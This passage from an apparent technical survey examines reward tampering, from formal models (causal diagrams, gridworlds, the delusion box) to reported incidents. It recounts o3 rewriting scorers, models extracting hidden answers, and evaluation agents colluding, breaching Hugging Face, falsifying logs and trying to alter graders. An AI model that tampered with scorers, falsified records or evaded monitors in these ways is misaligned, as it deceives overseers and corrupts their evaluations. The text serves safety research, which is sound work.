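For problems with a single decision, they prove that a diagram admits such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one set of probabilities consistent with the arrows produces the incentive, so without such a path, none can. For example, a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks has a path from its posts through the user's opinions to the clicks. Rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions removes that path and the incentive to change the user's opinions.

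If the diagram contains a path, the agent may or may not have an incentive to tamper. When the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by changing it. The definition also uses an inequality sign, so it covers losses as well as gains. If a monitor catches most edits to a scoring script and cancels the reward, the agent has an incentive to leave the script alone, even though the diagram has the same arrows as it would without a monitor.

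Diagrams also don't show which of two incentives is stronger, and their accuracy depends on the causal knowledge used to draw them. Incentives are defined for optimal policies, and a trained network may be far from optimal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentives from intentions, which concern an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, although the same graphical criteria apply to both.

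### A reward function that can change

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step $t$, the environment is in state $S_t$ and the agent takes action $A_t$. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and each state yields a reward. The usual version has one fixed reward function.

Everitt and colleagues give the reward function parameters that can change over time. $\Theta^R_t$ stands for the parameters of the implemented reward function at time $t$, and $\Theta^R_*$ for those of the intended one:

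$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta^R_t), \qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\Theta^R_*), \qquad \Theta^R_{t+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid \Theta^R_t, \Theta^R_*, S_t, A_t)$$

The agent receives the proxy reward $R_t$, while $R^*_t$ is the true reward. The third expression defines how the implemented function changes from one step to the next. The agent can edit the function through $A_t$, and a user who knows what was intended can correct it through $\Theta^R_*$.

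The model also includes a set of conditions, written as state-action pairs, under which the designers expect the implemented function to eventually match the intended one. Typical conditions are that the agent leaves the source code alone and does not interfere with the feedback that trains the function. An agent commits reward-function tampering if it influences $\Theta^R_t$ by causing one of these conditions to fail.

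The split between old error and reward drift carries over directly:

$$R_t - R^*_t = \underbrace{R(S_t;\Theta^R_1) - R(S_t;\Theta^R_*)}_{\text{old error}} + \underbrace{R(S_t;\Theta^R_t) - R(S_t;\Theta^R_1)}_{\text{drift}}$$

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the model with a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one tile at a time. It can push rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and the designers want diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area. The observed reward at each step is

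$$R_t = \Theta^R_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^R_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each of the two parameters is a tile on the board with the value $+1$ or $-1$, which flips when the agent steps onto the tile. The initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. Another tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, the user sets both parameters to their intended values, $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. The agent is not supposed to walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles.

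The reward per step then depends on both the goal area and the parameters:

| In the goal area | Initial values | After the user's correction | Both set to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The middle column of numbers is also the true reward. An ordinary agent that maximises observed reward sets both parameters to $+1$, which from the initial values takes a single step onto the diamond parameter's tile, and then collects rocks and diamonds alike. With one of each in the goal area, it receives 2 per step, while the true reward is 0, the same as for an empty goal area. If the episode were too short for the agent to reach the diamond parameter's tile and still deliver anything, it would have no reason to go there, although the diagram would have the same arrows.

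All of this agent's excess reward is drift. The initial function would have given 0 for one rock and one diamond, which happens to be correct, so the old error is 0 and the drift is 2. Another agent visits the user and delivers one diamond. The initial function would have given $-1$ and the corrected one gives $+1$, so the drift is again 2, but it cancels an old error of $-2$ and the observed reward equals the true reward. Nonzero drift therefore shows that the reward function has changed, but not whether the change was tampering.

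An agent can also tamper without changing its reward function. If it walks around the user, the parameters keep their initial values, so the drift is zero and the agent keeps earning reward for rocks. This counts as tampering in the model because the user would otherwise have corrected the function.

### Why a standard decision process cannot show tampering

The changing parameters can be included in a larger state, as in the previous section's defence of the fixed-reward theorems. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) make the same point in reverse in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, describing an MDP with a modifiable reward function as an ordinary MDP in which the modeller has drawn the state as two nodes. Merging the nodes doesn't change the transition probabilities or the rewards.

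An algorithm that receives only the merged decision process cannot distinguish tampering from intended behavior. Suppose a video game has the same board, and its designers added two switches that change the points for rocks and diamonds and meant players to use them. Stepping on a switch is good play in this game, yet its states, actions, transitions, rewards and best policy are identical to those of the tampering example.

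This is why the designers must specify the reward function and the intended conditions separately. If they listed only the condition about the parameter tiles, walking around the user would not count as tampering, even though the agent would behave the same way and do as much harm. For the coding assistant, the scoring script is an obvious part of the reward function. A shared library that the script imports is easier to overlook, but editing it can have the same effect as editing the script.

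### Inputs that can change

A reward function rarely has direct access to the state of the world. It works from an observation, such as a camera image or a results file. Everitt and colleagues model this with a partially observed decision process, in which

$$O_t = O(S_t;\Theta^O_t), \qquad R_t = R(O_1, A_1, \ldots, O_t, A_t;\Theta^R_t)$$

Here $S_t$ contains the features that matter for the task, and $\Theta^O_t$ describes how those features produce the observation. Some changes in $\Theta^O_t$ are harmless. For example, a robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows. The agent commits input tampering if it pushes $\Theta^O_t$ outside the range the designers intended. This incentive runs from the action through $\Theta^O$ and the observation to the reward, and the reward function can stay intact.

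The restriction to task-relevant features is necessary. If an agent holds a photograph of a diamond in front of its camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so the image's relation to the full state of the world has not changed. But the image no longer depends on where the real diamonds are.

In the second version of the gridworld, only the four tiles above and to the right of the agent are visible. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. Stepping on one tile adds a fake diamond to the view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to small pictures taped to the camera lens, which stay in view wherever the agent goes. Adding a fifth fake clears them all. The agent gets the most observed reward by stepping on the tile that adds fake diamonds until all four visible tiles show a diamond, then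 walking to the goal area, without having to move the real diamond.

In this example the agent and the reward function receive the same observations, so if the agent corrupts them to raise its reward, it can no longer see the board. This discourages tampering when the agent still needs that information. When the two have separate sources, the agent can tamper without losing information, so its incentive to tamper is stronger. The coding assistant, for example, can forge the results file and still run the program to see what it does.

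*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses a similar model, where "wireheading" means that an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The probability of an observation, $O(o \mid s', a)$, depends on both the action $a$ and the resulting state $s'$. If the action can shift the observation while the state stays the same, the agent can manipulate the measurement. The paper derives conditions under which manipulating it strictly beats doing the task.

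### Logs as delayed inputs

The same definition covers stored logs. In the formal model, a reward can depend on the whole history of observations and actions, and no later action can change it because the arrows only run forwards in time. A real grader instead reads a log, which the agent may be able to edit at any time before grading.

The coding assistant that deletes the log line about a test it switched off is engaged in input tampering, because it changes what the grader sees without changing the grader's standards. The task-relevant feature is whether the assistant switched off the test, and the grader observes that feature through the log. Roughly speaking, Everitt and colleagues define the relation between feature and input by how the input would change if someone had changed the feature at an earlier time. If the assistant had left the test on, an intact log would have had one line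 fewer. Once the assistant has deleted the line, the log looks the same whether or not the test was ever off. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also classifies its own two cases, a falsified report and a hidden observation, as input tampering.

When a script scores a session immediately, only actions within that session can affect the evidence. Grading it days later gives the agent more opportunities to do so, because every action in between that can reach the log also has an arrow into the grader's input. Developers can remove most of these arrows by having a separate process write the log to storage that the agent cannot alter. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will work indefinitely as agents become more capable.

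If the log is also training data for the next reward model, the deletion is also feedback tampering, which is a form of reward-function tampering. Restoring the log later would let the grader correct the session's grade, but the reward model would stay the same until the developers retrained it.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau study an extreme case of input tampering, in which an agent has complete control over what it observes. They place a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. As part of each action, the agent sends the box a program that transforms the environment's output before the agent receives it. The initial program passes everything through unchanged.

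They ask which agents would use the box, and model their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run it. A reinforcement-learning agent of this kind receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of its observation, so it can program the box to report 1 at every step. Let $P$ be its estimated probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

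$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns an average of 0.8, the threshold is about 83%. The threshold is below 1 whenever $\bar r$ is, so an agent that becomes certain enough about the box will use it however well it does at its task. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) restates the argument and compares the box to the experiments that gave wireheading its name, in which rats neglected to eat so they could stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through a wire.

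Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents also use the box. One seeks a goal defined by its observations, and the other tries to predict its observations correctly, which is easy once it writes them itself. An agent that seeks knowledge does not use the box consistently, because it learns nothing about the world from a signal it has programmed. Unlike the first two agents, the reinforcement-learning agent can replace the reward and let all other information through, so it can go on learning and planning while its reward no longer reflects anything in the environment.

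What it would plan for is its own preservation. In an extension of the model, the environment can overwrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a special case in which the only alternative code always produces zero reward, and they argue that the optimal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. They also remark that the Gödel machine, a design for agents that can rewrite their own code, would not prevent the use of the box. (A later section covers the remedy for reward-function tampering that came out of that design.)

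They argue for most of these results without proving them as theorems. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, have since tried to formalise and prove the failures that researchers commonly attribute to AIXI when it is part of its own environment.

### What an agent cannot learn from a corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that an agent trying to maximise the true reward cannot, in general, work out which observed rewards to distrust. The paper adds a corruption function $C_s$ to an MDP, which turns the true reward $\dot R(s)$ of a state into the observed reward $\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$. In the paper's example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward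 into 1, and elsewhere it may change nothing.

They measure performance by regret, the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy for that environment. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then for any policy $\pi$

$$\max_\mu \mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\, \max_{\pi'}\max_\mu \mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi')$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the possible environments. So even the best policy's worst case is at least half as bad as the worst case of the worst policy.

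The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the mirror image replaces each true reward $\dot R(s)$ with $1 - \dot R(s)$ and adjusts the corruption so that every observed reward stays the same. An agent has the same experience in both environments, so it behaves identically, and its total true rewards in the two environments over $t$ steps add up to $t$. Suppose that over 100 steps the best possible total in one environment is 90 and the worst is 10. The mirror image then has the same best and worst totals. A policy that earns 70 in the first environment earns 30 in the second, with regrets of 20 and 60. A policy that earns 50 in each has the lowest worst-case regret, 40, which is half the maximum of 80.

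For the robot, this means avoiding the shower is no safer than standing in it. The reward for baking cakes instead might be the corrupt one, and the reward in the shower might be real. People can tell which is corrupt because they have information about showers and cakes that did not come through the robot's reward sensor.

The theorem allows any corruption, which is a very pessimistic assumption. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider easier environments, where the agent can reach and stay in any state, most states have a reasonably high true reward, and only a few are corrupt. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. In some classes of these environments, both agents' average regret per step still approaches $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states,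 the agents can lose 99% of the attainable reward.

Two corrupt states are enough for this. After exploring, the second agent settles on the state with the highest observed reward. In another environment with the same observed rewards, that state has the lowest true reward, and the state with the lowest observed reward has the highest true reward. The agent has no data that could distinguish the two environments, so better reasoning would not help.

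The KL and chi-squared bounds avoid this impossibility because they rely on human grades of reference responses, which provide information about the true reward without passing through the proxy. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can also learn the true reward if it receives feedback on each state while in other states, provided that one of those other states is known to be safe or that most of them are guaranteed to give accurate feedback. Decoupled approval, covered in a later section, develops this idea.

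## What language models do when their reward is within reach

The formal model shows when tampering benefits a policy, but not whether a trained language model will try it. The evidence on that question comes from experiments, tests of new models and one large security incident. Most of it concerns evaluation scores, which people read after a test and which are never used to update the model's parameters. A training reward is used to update them, so it can reinforce tampering. The evidence includes both models that altered a scorer or its input and models that gamed a scorer without altering it.

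### A reward file that models could edit

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist or rubric so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the models a new task in which the code that computed the reward was in a file the models could edit. In a small share of trials, a model rewrote the file to give itself a higher score.

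The experiment shows that training on gaming can lead a model to try to tamper with its reward function. The edited score was never used in training, so the experiment doesn't show how a successful attempt would affect later training.

### Cheating on evaluations

A year later, models were altering scorers without any special curriculum. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, gave OpenAI's o3 and other models tasks in programming and AI research. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 once replaced the code that judged its programs with a version that always reported success. In another case, o3 returned the correct answer that the scorer had already computed and stopped the scorer from measuring the real running time. Copying the answer is gaming, but falsifying the running time corrupts the scorer's input.

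METR found reward hacking, a term that covers both gaming and tampering, in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times higher, or at least 30%, and on one task o3 did it in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher because o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, though the tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

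These counts are probably too low. METR looked for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench and used another model as a monitor on HCAST, then reviewed the flagged runs by hand. It also tried both methods on the same set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found five cases. Both methods found two of them, the monitor alone found two more, and the score check alone found one. If the methods miss cases independently, that overlap suggests about six cases in total, but the numbers are too small to rely on.

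Misunderstanding the task explains little of this. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. When the prompt presented that task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. Human testers had cash incentives for high scores, and METR knows of only one who did anything similar, but they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

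None of these scores was used as a training reward. METR points out that o3 was not rewarded for scoring well, and treats its behaviour as evidence of what earlier training had reinforced.

Gaming can make a score nearly meaningless even when the scorer is intact. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In the two examples it gives, the model obtained information about hidden tests and extracted source code that contained the expected answer, both without altering the scorer.

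METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data at all for several of the longest tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

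The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempts to cheat in all five models it tested for them, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The article reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The tests measured hacking skill, and AISI counted any action outside a task's permitted scope, so the rate covers more than tampering with a scorer. Unlike o3, which described its cheating openly, these models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss some cases.

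### Agents that worked on their scorer together

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can exploit a given security flaw, which the model proves by submitting a hidden string called a flag. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done.

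According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours they could produce the flag for any task without solving it. They did not simply submit these flags, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so simply submitting the flags would have worked.

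Groups of agents therefore tried to make cheating look legitimate. Some worked on replacing the program they were supposed to attack with an easier one, some on falsifying transcripts and logs, and some on altering the grading process. If the score had been a training reward, falsifying logs would have been input tampering, and altering the grading process would have been reward-function tampering. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

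OpenAI's technical report on the incident says instead that the agents were looking for solutions online. The two accounts overlap: in a summary, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, lists finding solutions among the agents' reasons but says that learning about the scorer was the most common one. METR's conclusion rests on direct evidence, about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. But the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable, because there was so much text.

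The accounts of log tampering are also hard to reconcile. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts by making one command appear in the record while another ran. Greenblatt describes the falsifications as small tests that were easy to notice, and saw no agent change the original transcript afterwards. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. These accounts could all be true if the graders and monitors receive a different record from the one METR studied.

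Here the agents had a strong incentive to alter the scorer and its inputs and spent days trying, but they only partly succeeded. OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers as well as the automated grader.

### Cheating that earned training reward

The clearest cases of models learning from a reward they had cheated for come from model developers. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. Because cheating earned real training reward, the model learned to do it. It then also behaved worse in tests unrelated to the coding tasks.

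After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the models involved. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could compare its outputs with the original's. The agent gained access to where the original was stored and copied it into its submission. It received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. This is gaming, even though the agent broke into part of the environment, because the grader presumably ran as written and the submission did match the library.

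Another case is harder to classify. OpenAI told an agent to publish a post on a test site with a particular "updated" time, but the site's interface offered no way to set that time. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly. It did what the task literally asked for, but if a checker then read the time from the site, the agent had also written the checker's input. As with the request to rewrite outdated tests in the first section, whether this is tampering depends on what the designers meant to allow. OpenAI counts it as out of bounds.

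OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident, and that this kind of probing became more common in a run it examined. Most of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI lists direct manipulation of grading infrastructure among the known forms of reward hacking, but no agent rewrote the grader in the two training cases it describes in detail. Those cases are therefore stronger evidence that training reinforces breaking into systems than that it reinforces tampering with the reward function.

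A weak checker does not always lead to frequent reward hacking. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the open research group EleutherAI could not get high rates of it in any training run it was able to study. Many of the apparent hacks it saw were genuine attempts at the task, with bugs that the tests had missed. One possible reason for the low rates is that the models rarely tried hacks, so training had little to reinforce.

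### Turner's objection

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training on reward does not generally produce models that want reward, although the discussion above might suggest that it does. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A trained policy can earn a great deal of reward without being a reward optimizer.

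His argument starts from the mechanics of reward, which is a number the training algorithm uses to strengthen some computations in the network. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. A plan to press the reward button has never led to reward, so training has not strengthened it. The robot may even avoid pressing the button because it understands that doing so would change its future behaviour and it would stop putting rubbish away.

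Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward does not show that they will aim for it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms converge to the best policy for a reward function, but he does not think they apply to real systems, which would explore much less thoroughly than the theorems require. He later limited the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from sampled behaviour without planning in a model of the world.

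### After one episode of tampering

The argument does not rule out tampering, because a policy can learn to tamper without wanting reward. As a simple case, take the coding assistant again, with a scoring script that the developers restore after each session. The assistant tampers with probability $p$, and training adjusts the log-odds $z = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. REINFORCE, the plainest policy-gradient method, makes this update after each session:

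$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,(R - b)\,\frac{\partial \log P(\text{choice})}{\partial z}$$

$R$ is the session's score, $b$ is a baseline such as the recent average score, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The derivative is $1-p$ if the assistant tampered and $-p$ if it didn't.

Suppose every honest session earns the same score and tampering adds $g$ points. Until the assistant tampers, $R$ equals $b$ and $z$ does not change, however large $g$ is, because the algorithm has no data about $g$. This is the strongest form of Turner's point. But the first session with tampering raises $z$ by about $\alpha g$, which multiplies a small $p$ by about $e^{\alpha g}$.

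With $p = 1/10{,}000$, $g = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the assistant takes 10,000 sessions on average to tamper for the first time. The update then multiplies $p$ by 2.7, so the next wait is about 3,700 sessions, and the one after that about 1,400. The waits after the first total only about 5,800 sessions. After about ten sessions with tampering, $p$ is near one half. The calculation doesn't assume that the policy represents reward or aims for it.

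Tampering spreads much more slowly when it gains less. With $g = 0.5$, each success multiplies $p$ by only 1.05, and $p$ takes about 205,000 sessions to reach one half. But some training methods divide $R - b$ by the standard deviation of the scores in a batch. If 15 of 16 sessions in a batch have no tampering and score the same, the result for the session with tampering is $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$ whether it gained 10 points or 0.5, so tampering with a small gain no longer spreads slowly.

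Turner doesn't dispute that an AI that hits its reward button while exploring early in training would become more likely to do so again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can understand what pressing it would do. He expects a sufficiently reflective AI not to seek the button on its own. For a language model that works with files, keeping the button out of reach means securing the scorer, which was also the practical lesson of the evaluations.

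Punishing tampering applies the same update with the opposite sign, but only to tampering that a monitor catches. If the monitor catches only obvious edits, training makes those rarer and subtle ones more common. METR warns of this effect and prefers to use the monitor to find exploits and then repair the scorer.

REINFORCE credits the choices in a session only with that session's score, so it does not reinforce an edit that persists and raises only later scores. It credits those higher scores to whatever choices the policy made in the later sessions. If the edited script gives every session full marks, $R - b$ soon settles at zero, and the policy stops learning from the score. The drift can be very large in this case even though training never taught the policy to cause it.

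### Agents that plan

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would tamper, but their argument concerns a different kind of agent, an idealised one that learns its goal from observations and plans in an unknown environment. When people send it a large reward because something in the world is satisfactory, it may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because reward has accompanied every success it has seen. It then has a reason to take control of the reward. The corrupted rewards in the previous section create the same ambiguity.

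Such an agent can tamper without having done so before, as long as its model of the world predicts that tampering brings reward. The assistant in the calculation above had to stumble on tampering first. Turner accepts that AIXI, the theoretical agent from the previous section, would seize its reward, but he considers this irrelevant to the systems people train. So the two sides disagree more about which agent future systems will resemble than about the mathematics.

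Language models fall somewhere in between. They can reason about graders before any training on rewards, because their training text describes graders, tests and cheating. Their first attempt at tampering therefore need not be an accident, and the starting probability $p$ can be far higher than one in 10,000. Turner notes that he has not tried to analyse reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model.

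### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented papers, articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewards some feature $f$ of computer code, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. With $G$ for the grader and $D$ for the other authority, the measure is

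$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Each term is the percentage of the time that copy writes code with the feature rather than its opposite. If the first copy does so 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always uses the feature has a gap of zero, and one that follows the other authority instead of the grader has a negative gap.

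In a training run of o3 that included no safety training, the gap tended to grow from the early to the late versions of the model, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed close to zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what the model thought the grader rewarded. One honesty test required the model to promise not to use a forbidden tool that it needed for its task, then gave it a chance to break the promise.

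To check their method, Højmark and colleagues used models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. One had an average gap of 86 points on a question about coding style, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The gap changed far less for a second model, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned to hack less thoroughly.

These results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning leaves a model indifferent to its grader. They don't refute Turner's claim about what agents value for its own sake, because a model might please the grader to protect some other goal, and the measure doesn't distinguish that from pleasing the grader for its own sake. A large gap also doesn't show that a model would alter its grader. Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking for a similar reason. A model can skip difficult tests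 out of a narrow habit without considering the grader at all, and a reward-seeking model may behave well because it thinks good behaviour earns reward.

On tasks like those in training, whether a model edits the script out of habit or as part of a plan makes little difference to reward drift, because both raise the score equally. The motive matters more when the developers close one loophole or give the model a new task. A narrow habit may then no longer apply, while a model that seeks reward has a reason to look for another way to get it.

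According to Greenblatt, some of the Hugging Face agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do that, nor would one acting on a fixed habit learned from a particular scorer, so neither description fits these agents well.

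## How a policy shapes the feedback that trains its reward model

Most of the scorers in the last section were programs, so changing one meant changing a file or its input. A policy can change a reward model without touching any file, through the comparisons that train it. Each item in the training data has a prompt $x$, two responses $y$ and $y'$, and a label $\ell$ for the one the rater prefers. The probability that a particular comparison enters the data is proportional to

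$$D(x)\;\cdot\;\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi(y'\mid x)\;\cdot\;q(\ell\mid x,y,y')\;\cdot\;s(x,y,y',\ell)$$

where $q$ is the probability that a rater holds this opinion and $s$ is the probability that the rater records it. The policy $\pi$ appears in the formula directly, because developers usually sample the responses from it. In a deployed product it can also affect $s$, by changing who bothers to rate, and $q$, by changing what raters believe or want.

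Some of these effects are more serious than others. If the policy only changes which responses people compare, their opinion of each pair stays the same. With enough varied comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, training would then recover the same preferences whichever policy wrote the responses, so drift can only come from gaps in the data. But if people with one opinion give feedback less often than people with the other, or if opinions change, even unlimited data will produce a different reward model.

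### Bias that comes with quality

A comparison records which response a rater preferred, but not why. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show that when a model's better answers share an unwanted trait, RLHF can reinforce that trait. They use "alignment tampering" for cases where a model influences its own preference data in a way that makes RLHF reinforce undesired behaviour.

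The main experiment uses the word "AI" as a harmless stand-in for a bias. Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, was fine-tuned to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing the phrase "can you". Some answers were helpful and safe and kept mentioning AI, while others avoided the word but were unhelpful and harmful. After this training, 42.4% of the model's answers to these prompts were biased, compared with 11.8% for other prompts.

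They then ran ordinary RLHF on this model. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt became a training pair. As a check, 20 crowdworkers picked the best and worst answers for 1,000 prompts, 993 of which were usable.

| Which answer in the pair is biased | GPT-4.1's labels | Human labels |
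|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| Only the rejected one | 0.12% | 1.31% |
| Both | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 58.41% |

About a fifth of the source prompts contain the phrase "can you". At the rates above, roughly half of all sets of four answers should include a biased one, and the biased answer usually came first. As a result, the trait appeared in 44% of the chosen answers, though fewer than one in five of all answers had it.

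When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" in 79.4% of cases. The reward model trained on its rankings learned the opposite preference, favoring the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of similar pairs. The labels were honest, but the reward model learned this preference because the data almost never paired a good answer without the word with a bad answer that contained it.

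Training then raised the share of biased answers from 0.194 to 1.00, both with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. Best-of-16 sampling raised the share from 0.20 to 0.60. GPT-4.1 also rated the answers as better, so a team that tracked only quality would have thought the training was going well. Nine other biases, including sexist claims, promotion of Tesla and appeals to keep the model running, also grew under best-of-$n$ sampling.

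### The same rise under unbiased reward models

The changed reward model explains only part of this. Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-$n$ experiment with four reward models that other groups had trained. All four usually gave higher scores to answers without "AI" when the content was otherwise similar, yet the share of biased answers still rose with $n$. The tampering model's biased answers were better, and their quality raised their scores. A correlation between bias and quality in the outputs is therefore enough to amplify the bias, even if the proxy never changes.

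Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule for a fixed reward. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response has some trait and 0 if it does not. The best policy under a KL penalty reweights the reference policy by $w = \exp(\hat r/\beta)$, so the trait's frequency under the best policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g\,w]/\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]$ for a given prompt. Subtracting the reference policy's frequency gives

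$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(g,\,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}$$

The trait becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with $w$ among the reference policy's responses. This holds whether $\hat r$ depends on the trait itself or on something that accompanies it.

Best-of-$n$ sampling follows a similar rule. Suppose a share $p$ of answers are biased and every biased answer outscores every unbiased one. Best-of-$n$ then returns a biased answer with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. In a version of the experiment without the trigger phrase, $p$ was 45.4%, so the formula predicts 70% for $n=2$ and 91% for $n=4$. The measured shares were 65.0% and 81.6%, which suggests the assumption was roughly correct.

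A rough comparison suggests that most of the pressure towards "AI" in the main experiment came from the quality of the answers, and fairly little from the change to the reward model. The changed reward model scored the tampering model's biased answers 8.5 points higher on average than its unbiased ones, but only 0.6 points higher when the two answers were matched to have similar content. A different model wrote the matched answers, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The pressure from quality is old error in the sense used earlier, and the KL and chi-squared bounds apply to it.

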